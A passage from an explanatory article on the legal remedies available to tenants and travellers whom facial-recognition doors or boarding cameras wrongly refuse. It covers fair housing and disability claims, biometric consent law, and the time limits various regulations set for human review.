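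Tenants rarely have the figures needed for a claim of that kind. If a door refused Black women on 2 percent of attempts and everyone else on 1 percent, no single tenant would notice the pattern, and the landlord may not keep a log. Families could have a better case than they realise, because software recognises growing children less reliably than adults. Tenants can still sue, but government help is less likely since an executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent.

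Disability claims are easier, since the tenant doesn't have to prove anything about other people. A landlord must make a reasonable change to the rules if a disabled person needs it to have equal use of their home. Someone with facial paralysis, or a neck too stiff to face a high camera, can ask in writing for a fob. A fob costs so little that a landlord would struggle to call the request unreasonable. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse attributes this duty to the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), but its footnote cites the Fair Housing Act. The ADA mainly covers government-run housing and the parts of private buildings open to the public, such as a letting office.

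Neither route helps a tenant who is just hard to photograph or whose picture is out of date. They have no disability, and their trouble may have nothing to do with race or family. They would need a law that gives every tenant a key, as a bill before the New York State Senate would. Illinois law falls in between. Its biometric privacy law requires landlords to get informed consent before collecting a tenant's face data, and lets tenants sue landlords who don't.

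A tenant can also complain to the federal housing department. According to GAO, the department tries to get the two sides to agree before it issues a charge or dismisses the complaint, and the Justice Department can take some cases to court. A court can order a landlord to change the policy and pay damages. This is a powerful remedy for a tenant whom the door has refused for a year, but it doesn't help someone who needs to get in now.

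### From months to minutes

The time limits, where there are any, suit correspondence better than a locked door.

| Rule | How soon a human must act |
|---|---|
| GDPR, request for human intervention | Without undue delay, and normally within one month |
| UK data protection law | Broadly the same |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No time limit for helping a refused person |
| US memo M-25-21 | "Timely" |
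| Fair Housing Act, request for a reasonable change | Promptly, according to federal guidance |
| Fair Housing Act, federal investigation | Within 100 days, unless that is impracticable |
| US rules on disabled air passengers | An official must be available whenever the airline is operating at the airport |

The vagueness is sensible because Article 22 has to work for loans and job applications as well as for doors. A bank that reviewed a loan within a week would be quick, so a fixed limit of ten minutes would be unreasonable there.

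However, the GDPR's existing wording may already be enough, because it requires "suitable" safeguards and action without "undue" delay. Human intervention after the flight has left does not safeguard anything, so a court could reasonably hold that "suitable" means within minutes at a boarding gate. The Spanish data protection authority's example of the missed flight supports this reading. An operator would reply that the time limit is "normally within one month". Until a court or regulator decides, a passenger can't count on winning this argument.

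The last row of the table shows that the law can be stricter. Under the US Air Carrier Access Act, an airline must have a complaints resolution official available, in person or by phone, at every airport it serves, whenever it is operating there. The official can overrule any other employee's decision, except a pilot's safety decision. A blind passenger whom a boarding camera keeps rejecting can ask for this official and get a decision while the aircraft is still at the gate. The rule covers only complaints about disability, so a passenger whom the camera rejects because of glare does not have this right.
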